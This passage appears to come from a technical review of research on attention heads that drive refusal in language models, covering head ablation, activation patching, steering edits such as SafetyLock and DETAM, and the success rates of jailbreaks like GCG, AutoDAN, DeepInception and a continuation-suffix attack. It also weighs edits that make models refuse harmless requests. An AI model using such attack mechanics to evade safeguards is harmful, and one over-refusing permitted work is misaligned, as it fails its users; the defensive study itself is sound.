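The simplest way to check a ranking is to switch off the top heads and see whether this weakens refusal more than switching off the same number of random heads. Chu and colleagues switched off the top 1, 3 and 5 percent of each model's heads, ranked by detection score. They left the refusal heads on and measured how strongly those heads still pushed along the refusal direction. In all six models, the push fell sharply as they switched off more detection heads. Switching off random heads made hardly any difference, averaged over ten draws.

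The comparison somewhat overstates how much the detection heads matter. The team drew the random heads from the whole network, excluding the refusal heads, while the detection heads are mostly in the early and middle layers. Many of the random draws will therefore have included heads in late layers, which come after some of the refusal heads and can't affect them.

A fairer test draws its random heads from the same layers as the chosen heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ran one on GPT-2 small, an old model with 144 heads, on a task where the model must continue a repeated sequence of words. Huang used half of the examples to find the five heads whose removal hurt performance most, then removed them on the other half. The log-probability of the right answer fell by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051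 for random sets from the same layers. Matching the layers raised the baseline by far too little to explain the result. Chu and colleagues' finding would probably hold under the same control, though with a smaller gap.

Removing Huang's five heads also lowered the log-probability of right answers in simple arithmetic by about 0.27. In a larger rerun, Huang found no reliable sign that the damage was specific to the copying task. Similarly, removing a head can weaken refusals just because the model needs that head for everything, and amplifying such a head would reduce the model's capability on other tasks.

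Huang also found an error in existing code for removing heads. The code zeroed a slice of the attention block's output after the output projection, which sums the contributions of all the heads, so no slice belongs to a single head. The resulting ranking of heads had almost no correlation with the correct one (0.06), and the two shared none of their top five heads. Even with correct code, zeroing a head creates a condition that never occurs in training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar zeros rather than the loss of the head's function.

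The removal test for detection heads measured an internal signal. To measure the effect on behaviour, Chu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked 1 percent of all the components they had identified and attacked the models with GCG. The safety rate fell from 75 to 2 percent in Llama-3-8B and from 54 to 40 percent in Llama-2-7B. These components include MLP neurons as well as both kinds of head, and the test had no random removals for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the heads matter on their own.

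### Swapping outputs between prompts

Activation patching avoids the unnatural zeros by replacing a head's output on one prompt with the same head's output on another. Chu and colleagues swapped the detection heads' outputs this way and left everything earlier in the network unchanged, so the swap can show whether the detection heads feed the refusal heads or whether both depend on something earlier.

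In the five models where harmless outputs closed 20 to 35 percent of the gap, the detection heads feed the refusal heads, but at least 65 percent of the difference reaches the refusal heads by other routes. The MLPs are probably one of these routes, because removing the neurons that push along the refusal direction weakened the refusal heads more than removing detection heads did.

In Llama-3-8B, the same swap closed almost none of the gap, which was much smaller than in the other models. Yet doubling only the detection heads raised this model's safety rate against GCG from 72 to 97 percent, so the detection heads must strengthen refusal mostly without going through the heads with high refusal alignment. This result shows that a ranking can pick useful heads even when the theory behind it fits the model badly.

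Researchers can also use patching to choose the heads. In a 2023 experiment on Llama-2-7B-chat, researchers wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests of the form "Tell me how to make a" followed by an object. They measured refusal as the model's score for "Sorry" as the first word minus its score for "Sure". They then copied the outputs of individual heads from a harmful run into a harmless one and kept the heads that raised this difference most. Patching six heads in layers 5 to 10, at a single formatting token after the request, was enough to make the model start refusing harmless requests, such as how to make a pie. Doubling the patched outputs made the refusals more explicit.

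This procedure tests whether changing a head changes the answer, which is what an editor wants to know. It is slower than computing the other scores because each head needs its own run. The narrow set of prompts may also have favoured heads that deal with dangerous objects. The six heads were sufficient for refusal but not necessary. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still firmly refused harmful requests, so it must have had other ways to refuse.

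Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* that refusal depends heavily on a small number of heads. Huang and colleagues confirmed this and propose spreading refusal over more heads by switching off heads at random during training.

### Would other prompts give the same heads?

With only 51 pairs, a few odd prompts could change which heads are selected. Chu and colleagues tested this by repeating the selection of refusal heads five times, each time with a random 80 percent of the pairs. They compared the resulting lists by Jaccard overlap, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap ranged from 0.79 in Guanaco-7B to 0.97 in Llama-3-8B. Each list holds the top 3 percent of heads, or 31, so two lists share about 27 heads at an overlap of 0.79 and nearly all of them at 0.97.

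The test is mild because two such samples share about 80 percent of their pairs. It shows that the list doesn't depend on a few prompts, but it can't show whether a different kind of harmful request, or the same requests in another language, would select the same heads. The team gives no overlap figure for detection heads, whose score depends more directly on the choice of individual words.

Huang and colleagues offer some further evidence of stability. They ranked the heads of Llama-2-7B separately for each of 50 harmful prompts, and the same four heads (two in layer 12 and two in layer 16) came near the top every time. However, all 50 prompts came from one dataset.

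### Where in the network the heads are

The methods disagree about depth, and part of the disagreement comes from the methods themselves. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, start from the layer where the refusal direction works best, which is layer 12 in Llama-3-8B and layer 14 in Llama-2-7B, out of 32 layers in each. They then work backwards. If $r$ is the direction at some layer, a head there contributes to it in proportion to the inner product of its output with

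$$r_v^{h} = (W_O^{h})^{\top} r,$$

and the matching direction one layer earlier is the sum of $(W_V^{h})^{\top} r_v^{h}$ over the heads, where $W_V^{h}$ is the matrix that computes a head's values. Repeating the step gives every earlier head a direction of its own. Since the search starts in the middle of the network, it can't find a head in a late layer.

| Selection rule | Study | Where the top heads lie |
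|---|---|---|
| Attention to the harmful word | Chu and colleagues | Early and middle layers |
| Refusal direction traced backwards from a middle layer | Yin and colleagues | Early and middle layers |
| Projection on one direction at the last prompt token | Huang and colleagues | Middle to upper layers |
| Projection on each layer's own direction during the answer | Chu and colleagues | Late layers |
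| Probe accuracy for harmful intent | Song and colleagues | Widely spread, but uneven from head to head |

The 2023 patching experiment, which tested behaviour directly, found its six heads in layers 5 to 10 of 32. This is consistent with early and middle heads detecting the harm in a request and later heads turning it into a refusal. The late position of Chu and colleagues' refusal heads is less certain, because their formula may favour late layers and they measure during the answer.

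An edit that adds a vector to the whole residual stream requires choosing one layer or a few. Yin and colleagues report that the refusal direction is rare in early layers and stable in the middle ones, so the middle is a sensible place to start. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* (2024) describes a blunter method, which removes one or more consecutive layers at a time and examines how the model responds to harmful prompts, stopping when the responses turn to nonsense. This finds the layers that are necessary for refusal, which may not be the layers where a stronger signal would help most.

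A layer that works for one behaviour may not work for another. Cai and colleagues added vectors at an early, a middle or a late layer in three models. In all three, the late layer worked best for lowercase answers and the middle layer for one-sentence answers. For ending with a question, the early layer worked best in Qwen3-8B. A layer chosen for truthfulness or writing style is therefore a poor guide to which layer will work for refusal, and the search for that layer has to use harmful requests.

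Edits to single heads can span several depths, but depth still affects what each edit does. A change to an early head passes through most of the model's layers, so it can both strengthen refusals and disturb other abilities through many routes. A change to a late head affects fewer layers, but a multiplier there can only amplify a signal that is still present at that depth.

Yin and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks suppress a group of heads in the early layers, while another group in the middle layers stays active. A multiplier has little effect on a nearly inactive head, so this suggests using multipliers on the middle-layer heads and added vectors on the early ones. However, doubling the output of Llama-3-8B's detection heads did help against GCG, so either the attack leaves those heads partly active or they aren't the ones it suppresses.

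The best heads to edit may also depend on how strongly the edit changes them, so Obidov and colleagues learn the selection and the scaling together instead of ranking heads beforehand.

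## Adding a safe direction to selected heads

Li and colleagues introduced Inference-Time Intervention in 2023 to make models more truthful. The method adds a fixed vector to the outputs of a few heads, and other researchers adapted it to refusals the following year. Even in the original experiments, a stronger edit made the model decline to answer more often.

### The original recipe

Li and colleagues worked mainly with LLaMA-7B and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions. The best probe on a single head distinguished true answers from false ones with 83.3 percent accuracy, but the model gave true answers far less often. The team wanted the model's answers to reflect the information the probes detected.

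The method shifts the output of each of the $K$ heads with the most accurate probes by $\alpha$ standard deviations along a direction. This direction is the head's average output on true answers minus its average output on false ones. Using the probe's own weights as the direction gave a best score of 34.8, compared with 42.3 for the difference of averages, so the direction that best separates two groups of outputs isn't necessarily the best one to push along.

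Each score is the share of answers that are truthful multiplied by the share that are informative. Truthfulness alone would be a poor target, because a model can avoid every falsehood by declining to answer. The test's standard prompt even instructs the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain.

Li and colleagues searched a grid of values for $K$ and $\alpha$, using 81 of the questions and averaging over five random seeds. As the edit got stronger, the score rose to a peak and then fell. They chose $K = 48$ and $\alpha = 15$ after weighing several measures. Raising $\alpha$ made the answers more truthful but also produced more replies of "I have no comment", much as a safety edit can produce over-refusal.

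The edit also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. The table shows perplexity, converted from the team's cross-entropy figures. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Truthful × informative (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 → 42.3 | 8.7 → 11.1 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 → 65.1 | 12.9 → 18.5 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 → 74.0 | 13.9 → 28.8 |

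Vicuna's score rose by more than 22 points, but its perplexity doubled, and its share of informative answers fell from about 93 to 84 percent. By contrast, LLaMA-7B's MMLU score rose from 35.7 to 40.2 percent, probably because MMLU's questions resemble those in TruthfulQA.

Li and colleagues also tried editing all 1,024 heads. The best strength dropped from 20 to 5, and the best score dropped from 42.3 to 35.4. One would expect this if most of the extra heads add disturbance and little signal. Part of the difference may also come from the probe, since the team trained a single probe on all the heads together for this test.

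Pushing in random directions seems to do little damage. A random push of 20 standard deviations raised LLaMA-7B's perplexity only from 8.7 to 8.9, so most of the damage seems to come from pushing along the truthful direction itself. However, a head's output may vary more along the truthful direction than along a random one, which would make each standard deviation a longer push and the comparison uneven.

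The method did badly in the later tests by Cai and colleagues and by Dutta and colleagues. But refusal may be an easier target, because safety training has already taught chat models to refuse, so the edit only has to bring out that behaviour.

### Restoring refusals after fine-tuning

Further training on as few as ten harmful examples can remove a chat model's refusals, and even harmless training data can weaken them. This is a problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because one original may have thousands of customised copies. *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SafetyLock, which adapts the recipe to restore refusals in all of these copies with almost no computation per copy.

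They start with pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same question. In one pair, the question asks whether the model agrees that a celebrity is an idiot. The safe reply declines to give an opinion, and the unsafe reply agrees. The team trains a probe on each head with 60 percent of the data and ranks the heads by accuracy on the rest. The direction for each selected head is the average difference over $N$ pairs and the last $r$ tokens of each reply:

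$$\theta = \frac{1}{Nr}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\left(z^{\text{safe}}_{i,j} - z^{\text{unsafe}}_{i,j}\right).$$

Like Chu and colleagues' score for refusal heads, this ranking can favour heads that don't help to cause the refusal.

The edit adds $\alpha\sigma\theta$, as in the original recipe, but $\sigma$ now has a separate value for each number in the head output. For the number at place $d$, the added amount is

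$$v_d = \alpha\,\sigma_d\,\theta_d, \qquad \sigma_d = \mathrm{std}(z_d\,\theta_d) = |\theta_d|\,\mathrm{std}(z_d).$$

Since $\theta_d$ appears twice, the added amount grows with its square, so the edit concentrates where safe and unsafe replies differ most. The squaring also puts $\alpha$ on a different scale from the one Li and colleagues used, so a value of 4 here can't be compared with their 15.

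Zhu and colleagues compute the directions once, from the original model, and add the same vectors to every fine-tuned copy. This works if fine-tuning shifts a head's output by the same amount $\delta$ on safe and unsafe replies, because the shift then cancels:

$$(z^{\text{safe}} + \delta) - (z^{\text{unsafe}} + \delta) = z^{\text{safe}} - z^{\text{unsafe}}.$$

Real fine-tuning may not be so even. In Llama-3-8B, the team checked the head with the most accurate probe, which is in layer 31, and found that its direction was nearly the same in the original and the copies. They checked only one head, so the stronger evidence is that the vectors worked in the copies.

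Computing the vectors takes 2 to 10 minutes, and writing them into the biases of a copy of the model takes less than 0.01 seconds. The team acknowledges that anyone who has the weights could remove the vectors, so the method suits a company that keeps the edited models on its own servers.

The team edited 24 heads in Llama-3-8B, or 2.3 percent of the total, and 48 in Llama-3-70B, or 0.9 percent. They tested copies of three models. Each copy had been fine-tuned on openly harmful replies, on ten examples that changed the assistant's identity, or on 50,000 ordinary instructions. They gave each copy 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 scored the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of replies that scored 5, before and after the edit.

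| Model | Harmful data | Identity data | Ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 70 → 3 | 53 → 1 | 54 → under 1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 46 → 4 | 16 → 6 | 31 → 5 |
| Mistral-Large-2 (123B) | 85 → 2 | 92 → 0 | 49 → 5 |

Zhu and colleagues say in their summary that harmful responses fell from 60 percent to below 1 percent in models fine-tuned on toxic data. Their detailed results are slightly worse, with 2 to 4 percent of replies still scoring 5 after fine-tuning on harmful data. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 49 to 0.2 percent for the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B but only from 81 to 17 percent for the fine-tuned Mistral-Large-2.

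The edit also lowered the success rates of four jailbreak methods against a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. GCG's rate fell from 74 to 10 percent and PAIR's from 70 to 14 percent. The rate for AutoDAN, which evolves natural-sounding prompts with a genetic algorithm, fell from 84 to 4 percent. The rate for DeepInception, which hides the request inside nested stories, fell from 98 to 2 percent.

### How many heads, and how strong a push

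In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues varied the number of edited heads and the strength of the edit separately in Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B. Most of the drop in harmfulness came from editing the first few heads. In Llama-3-8B, editing six heads, or 0.6 percent of the total, lowered the average harmfulness score from about 4.0 to 1.7 and the share of replies scoring 5 from 70 to around 15 percent. Harmfulness fell more slowly between six and 24 heads and was slightly higher at 96 than at 24. Llama-3-70B started with lower harmfulness but followed the same pattern.

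The rise in harmfulness at 96 heads suggests that the number of heads edited may matter more than their share of the total when comparing models. In Llama-3-8B, 96 heads are 9.4 percent of the total, but in Llama-3-70B they are only 1.9 percent. In the smaller model, 1.9 percent is about 19 heads, and adding heads was still reducing harmfulness at that point. The rise was small, though, especially in the larger model.

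To test different values of the edit strength $\alpha$, the team edited 24 heads in both models, although their final version for Llama-3-70B edits 48. Harmfulness fell sharply as $\alpha$ increased from 0 to 4, then rose gradually. The best values were between 4 and 6 for both models, and Llama-3-70B was less sensitive to the choice of $\alpha$.

This is direct evidence that too strong an edit can weaken refusal. The team's attack success rate on AdvBench can't show this alone, because it counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even gibberish. But the harmfulness scores GPT-4 assigned also rose, and gibberish is unlikely to explain that.

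The appendix reports only harmfulness, so it doesn't show how capability changes with either setting. At the chosen setting, Zhu and colleagues tested the model on eight general tasks, and its scores were equal to the original model's or slightly lower. On AddSub, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, the score fell from 86.3 to 85.6 percent. The share of 500 ordinary requests that got a normal response fell from 99.4 to 98.1 percent. This is a mild test of over-refusal, since ordinary requests rarely look harmful.

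These results show that a large safety gain can come with a small loss on those tests. But because they cover only one setting, we can't tell how close it is to a steep drop in capability. Doubling the number of heads might lower scores by another percentage point, or it might ruin the model.

### Moving outputs by more than a constant

An added vector shifts every output of a head by the same amount. Xiao, Wan and colleagues, in *Enhancing Multiple Dimensions of Trustworthiness in LLMs via Sparse Activation Control* (2024), use a more flexible edit. They fit one Gaussian distribution to a head's outputs under the unwanted behaviour, with mean $\mu_-$ and covariance $\Sigma_-$, and another to its outputs under the desired behaviour, with $\mu_+$ and $\Sigma_+$. The edit maps one distribution onto the other:

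$$z' = \Sigma_+^{1/2}\,\Sigma_-^{-1/2}\,(z - \mu_-) + \mu_+ .$$

If the two covariances are equal, this just adds $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, the difference between the averages. Otherwise, it also changes the spread of the outputs.

Xiao and colleagues chose the heads by patching between paired prompts, such as one about how to "kill" a Python process and one about how to "stop" it. They edited Llama-2-13B-chat to correct false assumptions in questions, to decline to state political or cultural preferences, and to answer harmless requests that look harmful. Declining to state preferences requires more refusals, while answering those harmless requests requires fewer. The heads controlling the three behaviours overlapped little, and editing for all three at once worked about as well as editing for each alone. None of the three tasks measures whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

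### Blending in the output from a refused request

In *Jailbreak Defense in LLM via Attention Head Analysis and Selective Intervention*, Arai, Shibahara and colleagues (2025) compare a head's output on a plain request that the model refuses with its output on a disguised version that the model answers. They then move the second output towards the first. On Llama-2-7b-chat, this cut the average attack success rate from 39.3 to 1.1 percent. Their earlier paper in Japanese, *LLMのアテンションヘッドに着目したジェイルブレイク攻撃の分析と防御手法の提案* (2025), describes how they chose the heads and tests a range of settings.

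The team took 20 GCG prompts that had succeeded against the model. On these prompts, the model gave "Sure" an average probability of 0.768 as its first word. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on the plain request and measured how much this probability changed. For about 93 percent of the heads, the average change was no more than 0.05 in either direction. But replacing the output of one head in layer 4 lowered the probability by 0.695, and replacing that of one in layer 8 lowered it by 0.663. The next three largest drops came from heads in layers 10, 14 and 4. These depths fit what Yin and colleagues found, that successful jailbreaks suppress a group of early heads, since restoring a suppressed output should help bring the refusal back.

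A deployed model receives only the disguised request, so it has no plain version to compare with. The team therefore uses $\bar z$, the head's average output over 20 other harmful requests that the model refused, and blends it in with a weight $\lambda$:

$$z' = (1-\lambda)\,z + \lambda\,\bar z = z + \lambda(\bar z - z).$$

The form on the right shows that blending adds a vector whose length depends on how far the output is from the refusal average. At $\lambda = 1$ the average replaces the output entirely, so the edit can't overshoot the average, whereas SafetyLock's $\alpha$ has no upper limit. But the output on a harmless request may be as far from the refusal average as the output on a harmful one, and blending will then push it towards refusal just as strongly. The team applies the blend only while the model produces the first token of its answer.

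Arai and colleagues tested the edit on 160 GCG prompts and 130 AutoDAN prompts. To measure over-refusal, they counted how many ordinary AlpacaEval requests the model newly refused. Each cell gives the GCG success rate, then the AutoDAN success rate, then the percentage of new refusals. Without the edit, GCG succeeded 45.0 percent of the time and AutoDAN 30.8 percent.

| Layers of the edited heads | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.75$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
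|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.3 / 30.8 / 0.0 | 11.3 / 30.8 / 0.0 | 13.8 / 30.8 / 0.0 |
| 10 | 18.8 / 11.5 / 1.4 | 13.8 / 3.1 / 3.5 | 15.6 / 1.5 / 11.3 |
| 4, 8 | 10.0 / 30.8 / 0.0 | 10.0 / 30.8 / 0.0 | 12.5 / 30.8 / 0.0 |
| 4, 8, 10 | 3.8 / 10.8 / 1.4 | 2.5 / 3.1 / 3.4 | 3.1 / 1.5 / 10.4 |
| 4, 8, 10, 14 | 1.9 / 3.1 / 2.6 | 0.6 / 0.7 / 9.6 | 2.5 / 0.0 / 28.3 |
| 4, 4, 8, 10, 14 | 1.9 / 3.1 / 2.7 | 0.6 / 0.7 / 8.9 | 0.6 / 0.0 / 25.7 |

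Even the widest of these edits changes only 0.5 percent of the model's heads. The team points out a trade-off: attack success generally falls as the edit includes more heads or uses a higher blending weight, while refusals of ordinary requests rise. But the increase in refusals depends heavily on which heads the edit includes. Editing the heads in layers 4 and 8 weakens GCG without causing new refusals, though it does nothing against AutoDAN. Adding the head in layer 10 stops most AutoDAN attacks but causes the first new refusals. Adding the head in layer 14 nearly triples those refusals at the two higher weights. Adding the second head in layer 4 changes very little.

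The best set of heads also depends on the strength. If an operator accepts new refusals on at most 3.5 percent of ordinary requests, the best choice in the table is four heads at $\lambda = 0.5$, three at 0.75 and two at 1. This supports Obidov and colleagues' argument that choosing the heads before the strength can miss the best edit. Editing four heads at 0.5 did slightly better than editing three at 0.75, although the difference against GCG was a single prompt.

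Ranking heads one at a time can also miss good combinations. The team paired the top head in layer 4 with a head in layer 9 that was not among the top five. At $\lambda = 0.75$, this pair held GCG to 2.5 percent and AutoDAN to 3.1 percent, with 3.6 percent new refusals, almost exactly matching the three top-ranked heads.

The team measured capability at three of the settings: three heads at 0.75, four at 0.5 and five at 0.75. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, no score fell by more than 2 percentage points. One of the tests, Winogrande, has two options per question, and the unedited model scored 51 percent, which is close to chance, so its score had almost no room to fall. The other three require only a brief answer or the next word, so they provide little evidence of how the edit affects long answers.

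The measure of attack success is also biased toward this kind of edit. It counts a reply as a refusal if any of a list of phrases appears in the first 32 tokens, and an edit to the first token could easily produce such a phrase. The list includes "Hello!", so a greeting counts as a refusal. The best figures are probably somewhat optimistic too, because the team compared settings on the same 290 attack prompts it used for the reported results.

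Arai and colleagues report in their later paper that the drop to 1.1 percent did not reduce response quality. In the earlier experiments, every setting that brought average attack success that low also made the model refuse at least 8.9 percent of ordinary requests. Either the team found a better setting for the later paper, or their measure of quality doesn't capture such refusals.

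## Switching heads off or redirecting their attention

Some heads push against refusal, so silencing them should make a model refuse more. Such a head has a negative refusal part $s_i$ in its write. Switching it off takes the whole write out of the residual stream:

$$\Delta = -w_i = |s_i|\,\hat r - u_i .$$

Removing the head pushes the model towards refusal by $|s_i|$ and discards the remainder $u_i$. The direct change is exactly the same size as the change from doubling the head, so removal isn't necessarily the gentler edit.

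### Heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models

Many reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, are easy to jailbreak. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found that several of these models detect the harm in a request but lose the refusal signal just before answering. They trained a probe on the last layer's residual stream to predict the probability that the model would refuse, which they called the refusal score. In models that did badly on safety tests, the score rose during the reasoning, levelled off at about the same height as in safer models, and then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer.

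Those last tokens are a fixed template that closes the reasoning. They are the same for harmless and harmful requests, so the drop must depend on something that attention heads bring in from earlier positions. To find the heads responsible, the team fed each head's write at the drop into the probe on its own:

$$s_{\ell,h} = W^{\top}\big(W_O^{\ell,h} z_{\ell,h}\big) + b,$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and bias. A small number of heads, mostly in the deeper layers, had strongly negative scores. The team named them refusal suppression heads and multiplied their outputs by zero. It also rescaled what remained to its normal length, to keep the model's text from collapsing.

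Removing 3 percent of heads brought the share of harmful outputs below 10 percent, and removing 10 percent of heads more than doubled the refusal score. The paper is not entirely clear about what the 3 and 10 percent are measured against, but it uses them as cut-offs for choosing heads, which suggests they are shares of all the heads in the model.

The two results come from different tests. The team generated answers only after removing 1 or 3 percent of heads, because removing many could make generation collapse. Nobody checked whether the model could still write a coherent refusal with 10 percent removed. Even at 3 percent, the team used a version of Llama Guard to check answers only for harmful content, so any garbled answers would have counted as successes for the edit.

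Yin, Leong and colleagues did not measure how switching heads off affects capability. Their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and ARC-C, a set of science questions, are for a second remedy, in which they fine-tuned two models on the 700 training examples with the largest drop in refusal score. Fine-tuning changed the scores only slightly. The 8B model went from 42.7 to 41.7 percent on MMLU-Pro and from 40.7 to 41.4 percent on ARC-C, while the 7B model went from 45.4 to 44.7 percent and from 41.8 to 41.2 percent.

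The team preferred fine-tuning for three reasons. One activation can serve several tasks, so removing it may damage the others. Models can also partly compensate for a missing component. Finally, head removal needs special infrastructure, though this applies mainly to the version with rescaling, because plain removal can be made directly in the weights.

### Removing a head compared with weakening it

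In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried halving a head's output instead of removing the head, but did not find the favorable trade-off between benefit and damage that simple scaling predicts. If removing a head works, halving its output should give half the benefit and, under the rough rule that damage grows with the square of the change, only a quarter of the damage.

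The paper is mainly about a kind of training, but an appendix tests whether changing selected heads makes a model comply with fewer jailbreaks. The team first screened heads with simple measures, the best of which was the change in the size of a head's output. They then tested removing the candidates on a training set of prompts and selected the heads whose removal reduced compliance most. The unedited model complied with about 74 percent of a separate set of jailbreak prompts, and removing the selected heads cut this substantially. Multiplying the heads' outputs by 0.5, 1.5 or 2 had weak and inconsistent effects, and so did adding a bias to their attention scores.

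After the removal, the model's behaviour on harmless instructions stayed close to normal, with or without extra text wrapped around them, so it wasn't simply refusing everything. Gautam and colleagues nonetheless describe full removal as a coarse edit.

Halving the heads' output may have achieved so little partly because the model either refuses or complies, and a small change may not be enough to switch it from one to the other. But some prompts should lie close to the point where the model switches, so this explanation predicts a smaller effect rather than an erratic one. The selection also favoured removal, because the team had picked the heads by testing what happened when they were removed. A search for heads that respond well to a multiplier of 0.5 might have found different ones. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out partial scaling in general, but it does show that an experimenter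 can't estimate the effect of removing a head by turning it down a little.

### Continuation heads

A language model learns to continue text long before it learns to refuse, and some heads seem to promote continuation. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a jailbreak that exploits this tendency to continue. The attacker takes a short suffix inviting the model to carry on and moves it from inside the request to just after the marker that ends the user's turn.

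In Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B, the team patched heads one at a time between the two versions of the prompt. In Llama-2, the heads with the largest effects were mostly in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27. The team then switched off the top heads individually. It used the name "continuation heads" for those whose removal made the jailbreak succeed less often, and "safety heads" for those that support refusal.

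Its defence, Head Competition Steering, doesn't remove the continuation heads. At every token it runs the model three times: once unchanged, once with the safety heads amplified and once with the continuation heads amplified. If $z$ now stands for the scores that each run gives to the possible next tokens, the model chooses from

$$z_{\text{HCS}} = z_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{safety}} - z_{\text{cont}}).$$

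The third run shows which tokens the continuation heads favour, and the subtraction steers the model away from them. The table gives attack success on two sets of 100 harmful requests, followed by two capability scores. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about the form of its answer.

| Model and heads used | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
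| Llama-2-7B, unedited | 26 | 58 | 47.1 | 31.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, random heads | 24 | 53 | 47.1 | 28.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, selected heads | 11 | 10 | 48.1 | 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unedited | 36 | 68 | 74.1 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random heads | 30 | 67 | 74.0 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, selected heads | 9 | 7 | 71.8 | 61.6 |

Random heads barely improved safety, so the gain depends on choosing the right ones. On Qwen, the method lowered the IFEval score by 10.9 points with the selected heads and 7.4 with random heads, which suggests that about two-thirds of the loss comes from combining the three runs, regardless of which heads are chosen. Measuring only MMLU would have greatly understated the loss in capability.

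The team also trained a small add-on to each model to imitate the edited version in a single run. Qwen's attack success rates stayed low, at 8 and 5 percent, and its IFEval score recovered to 71.9. This much safety therefore doesn't require a large loss in instruction following. However, all the safety figures come from answers cut off at 32 tokens, so they don't count harmful text that would have come later.

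It isn't clear how much the continuation heads add. When the team multiplied three safety heads in Llama-2 by 5 and left the continuation heads alone, attack success on both sets fell to 16 percent. The full method lowered it to 11 and 10 percent, but the two tests may also differ in other settings.

As a control, Deng and colleagues tested whether strengthening the safety heads would make the models classify 1,000 ordinary requests as harmful. They reversed the usual replies, asking the model to accept a request if it was harmful and refuse if it was harmless. Multiplying the safety heads by 5 raised the share of harmless requests that Llama-2 classified as harmful from 0.2 to 2.0 percent. Qwen's share stayed at zero at every strength, but this is weak evidence because a model that refused every request would also have scored zero.

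### Redirecting attention to the request

Switching a head off discards all of its output. In *DETAM*, Li, Jiang and Wei (2025) instead keep the head running and change which tokens it attends to. They propose that jailbreaks succeed by drawing attention away from the user's core request, so the defence should shift it back.

To choose heads, the team divides each jailbreak prompt into the core request and the attack text around it. $A(P)$ is a head's average attention to a token of the request, and $A(T)$ is its average attention to a token of the attack text. The score for one prompt is

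$$S = \frac{A(P)-A(T)}{A(P)} = 1 - \frac{A(T)}{A(P)} .$$

A head that gives each request token an attention weight of 0.02 and each attack token 0.01 scores 0.5, and one with the two weights reversed scores −1. The team averages $S$ over prompts the model resisted, subtracts the average over prompts that succeeded, and selects heads where the difference exceeds 0.1 for Llama-2-7B-chat or 0.03 for Vicuna-13B. The paper is inconsistent about the sign of this threshold, but only the version given here fits its explanation that the model attends more to the request when a defence works.

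The score can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit, so a few prompts where a head puts almost no attention on the request can dominate that head's average.

When a new prompt arrives, DETAM first asks a model to state the user's hidden intention in 20 tokens, and uses the reply to locate the core request. In the selected heads, it then multiplies the attention weights on the request's tokens by $\beta$ and rescales all the weights so that they still sum to one. The printed formula instead multiplies the attention mask by $\beta$. That would change nothing, because the mask is zero at every position a token may attend to. Adding $\ln\beta$ to the request tokens' scores before the softmax gives the effect that the text describes. If a head originally gave the request a share $p$ of its attention, the new share is

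$$p' = \frac{\beta p}{1+(\beta-1)p} .$$

With $\beta = 5$, the value the team uses, a 5 percent share becomes 21 percent and a 20 percent share becomes 56 percent. DETAM makes the change only for the first few tokens of the answer, where refusals usually begin. Asking for the intention separately roughly doubles the time per answer, though a small helper model could do it with less computation.

The table shows attack success rates, judged by whether the reply contained a refusal phrase. The team used WildJailbreak, whose prompts are modelled on tactics real users have tried, to test the method on unseen attacks.

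| Model | Attacks | Unedited | DETAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Average of five | 46.0 | 1.2 |
| Vicuna-13B | Average of five | 81.8 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Average of three | 63.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Average of three | 25.0 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | WildJailbreak | 18.5 | 10.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | WildJailbreak | 76.5 | 26.5 |

DETAM did much worse on WildJailbreak than on the standard attacks. It also raised the share of XSTest's 250 harmless questions that Llama-2 refused from 32 percent to 66.4 percent. Li, Jiang and Wei present this as an advantage because two competing defences reached about 78 percent, but refusing two-thirds of these questions is still a large loss of helpfulness.

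One likely reason is that XSTest questions contain no attack text, so the edit has no distraction to remove and only makes the model attend more closely to words that look harmful. On a harder set from OR-Bench, refusals fell from 92 to 86 percent, although the unedited model already refused so often that the rate had little room to rise. The share of IFEval prompts on which the model followed every instruction fell from 29.4 to 26.6 percent under strict marking.

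### Reusing the heads in a related model

The team edited heads in Llama-3-8B at the same positions as those it had selected in Llama-2. This lowered the success rate of one attack, which uses random search to find an effective suffix, from 96 to 4 percent. Editing the same number of randomly chosen heads lowered it to 22 percent. Redirecting attention in almost any heads therefore seems to stop most of these attacks, and careful selection lowers the success rate by another 18 points.

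The transfer is surprising because Meta trained the two models separately. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so there is no reason for head 5 in a layer of Llama-2 to do the same job as head 5 in Llama-3. The useful heads could well be at similar depths in both models. Testing random heads from the same layers would show whether the transfer depends on more than depth, but the paper's comparison doesn't include this control.

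### Sharpening every head

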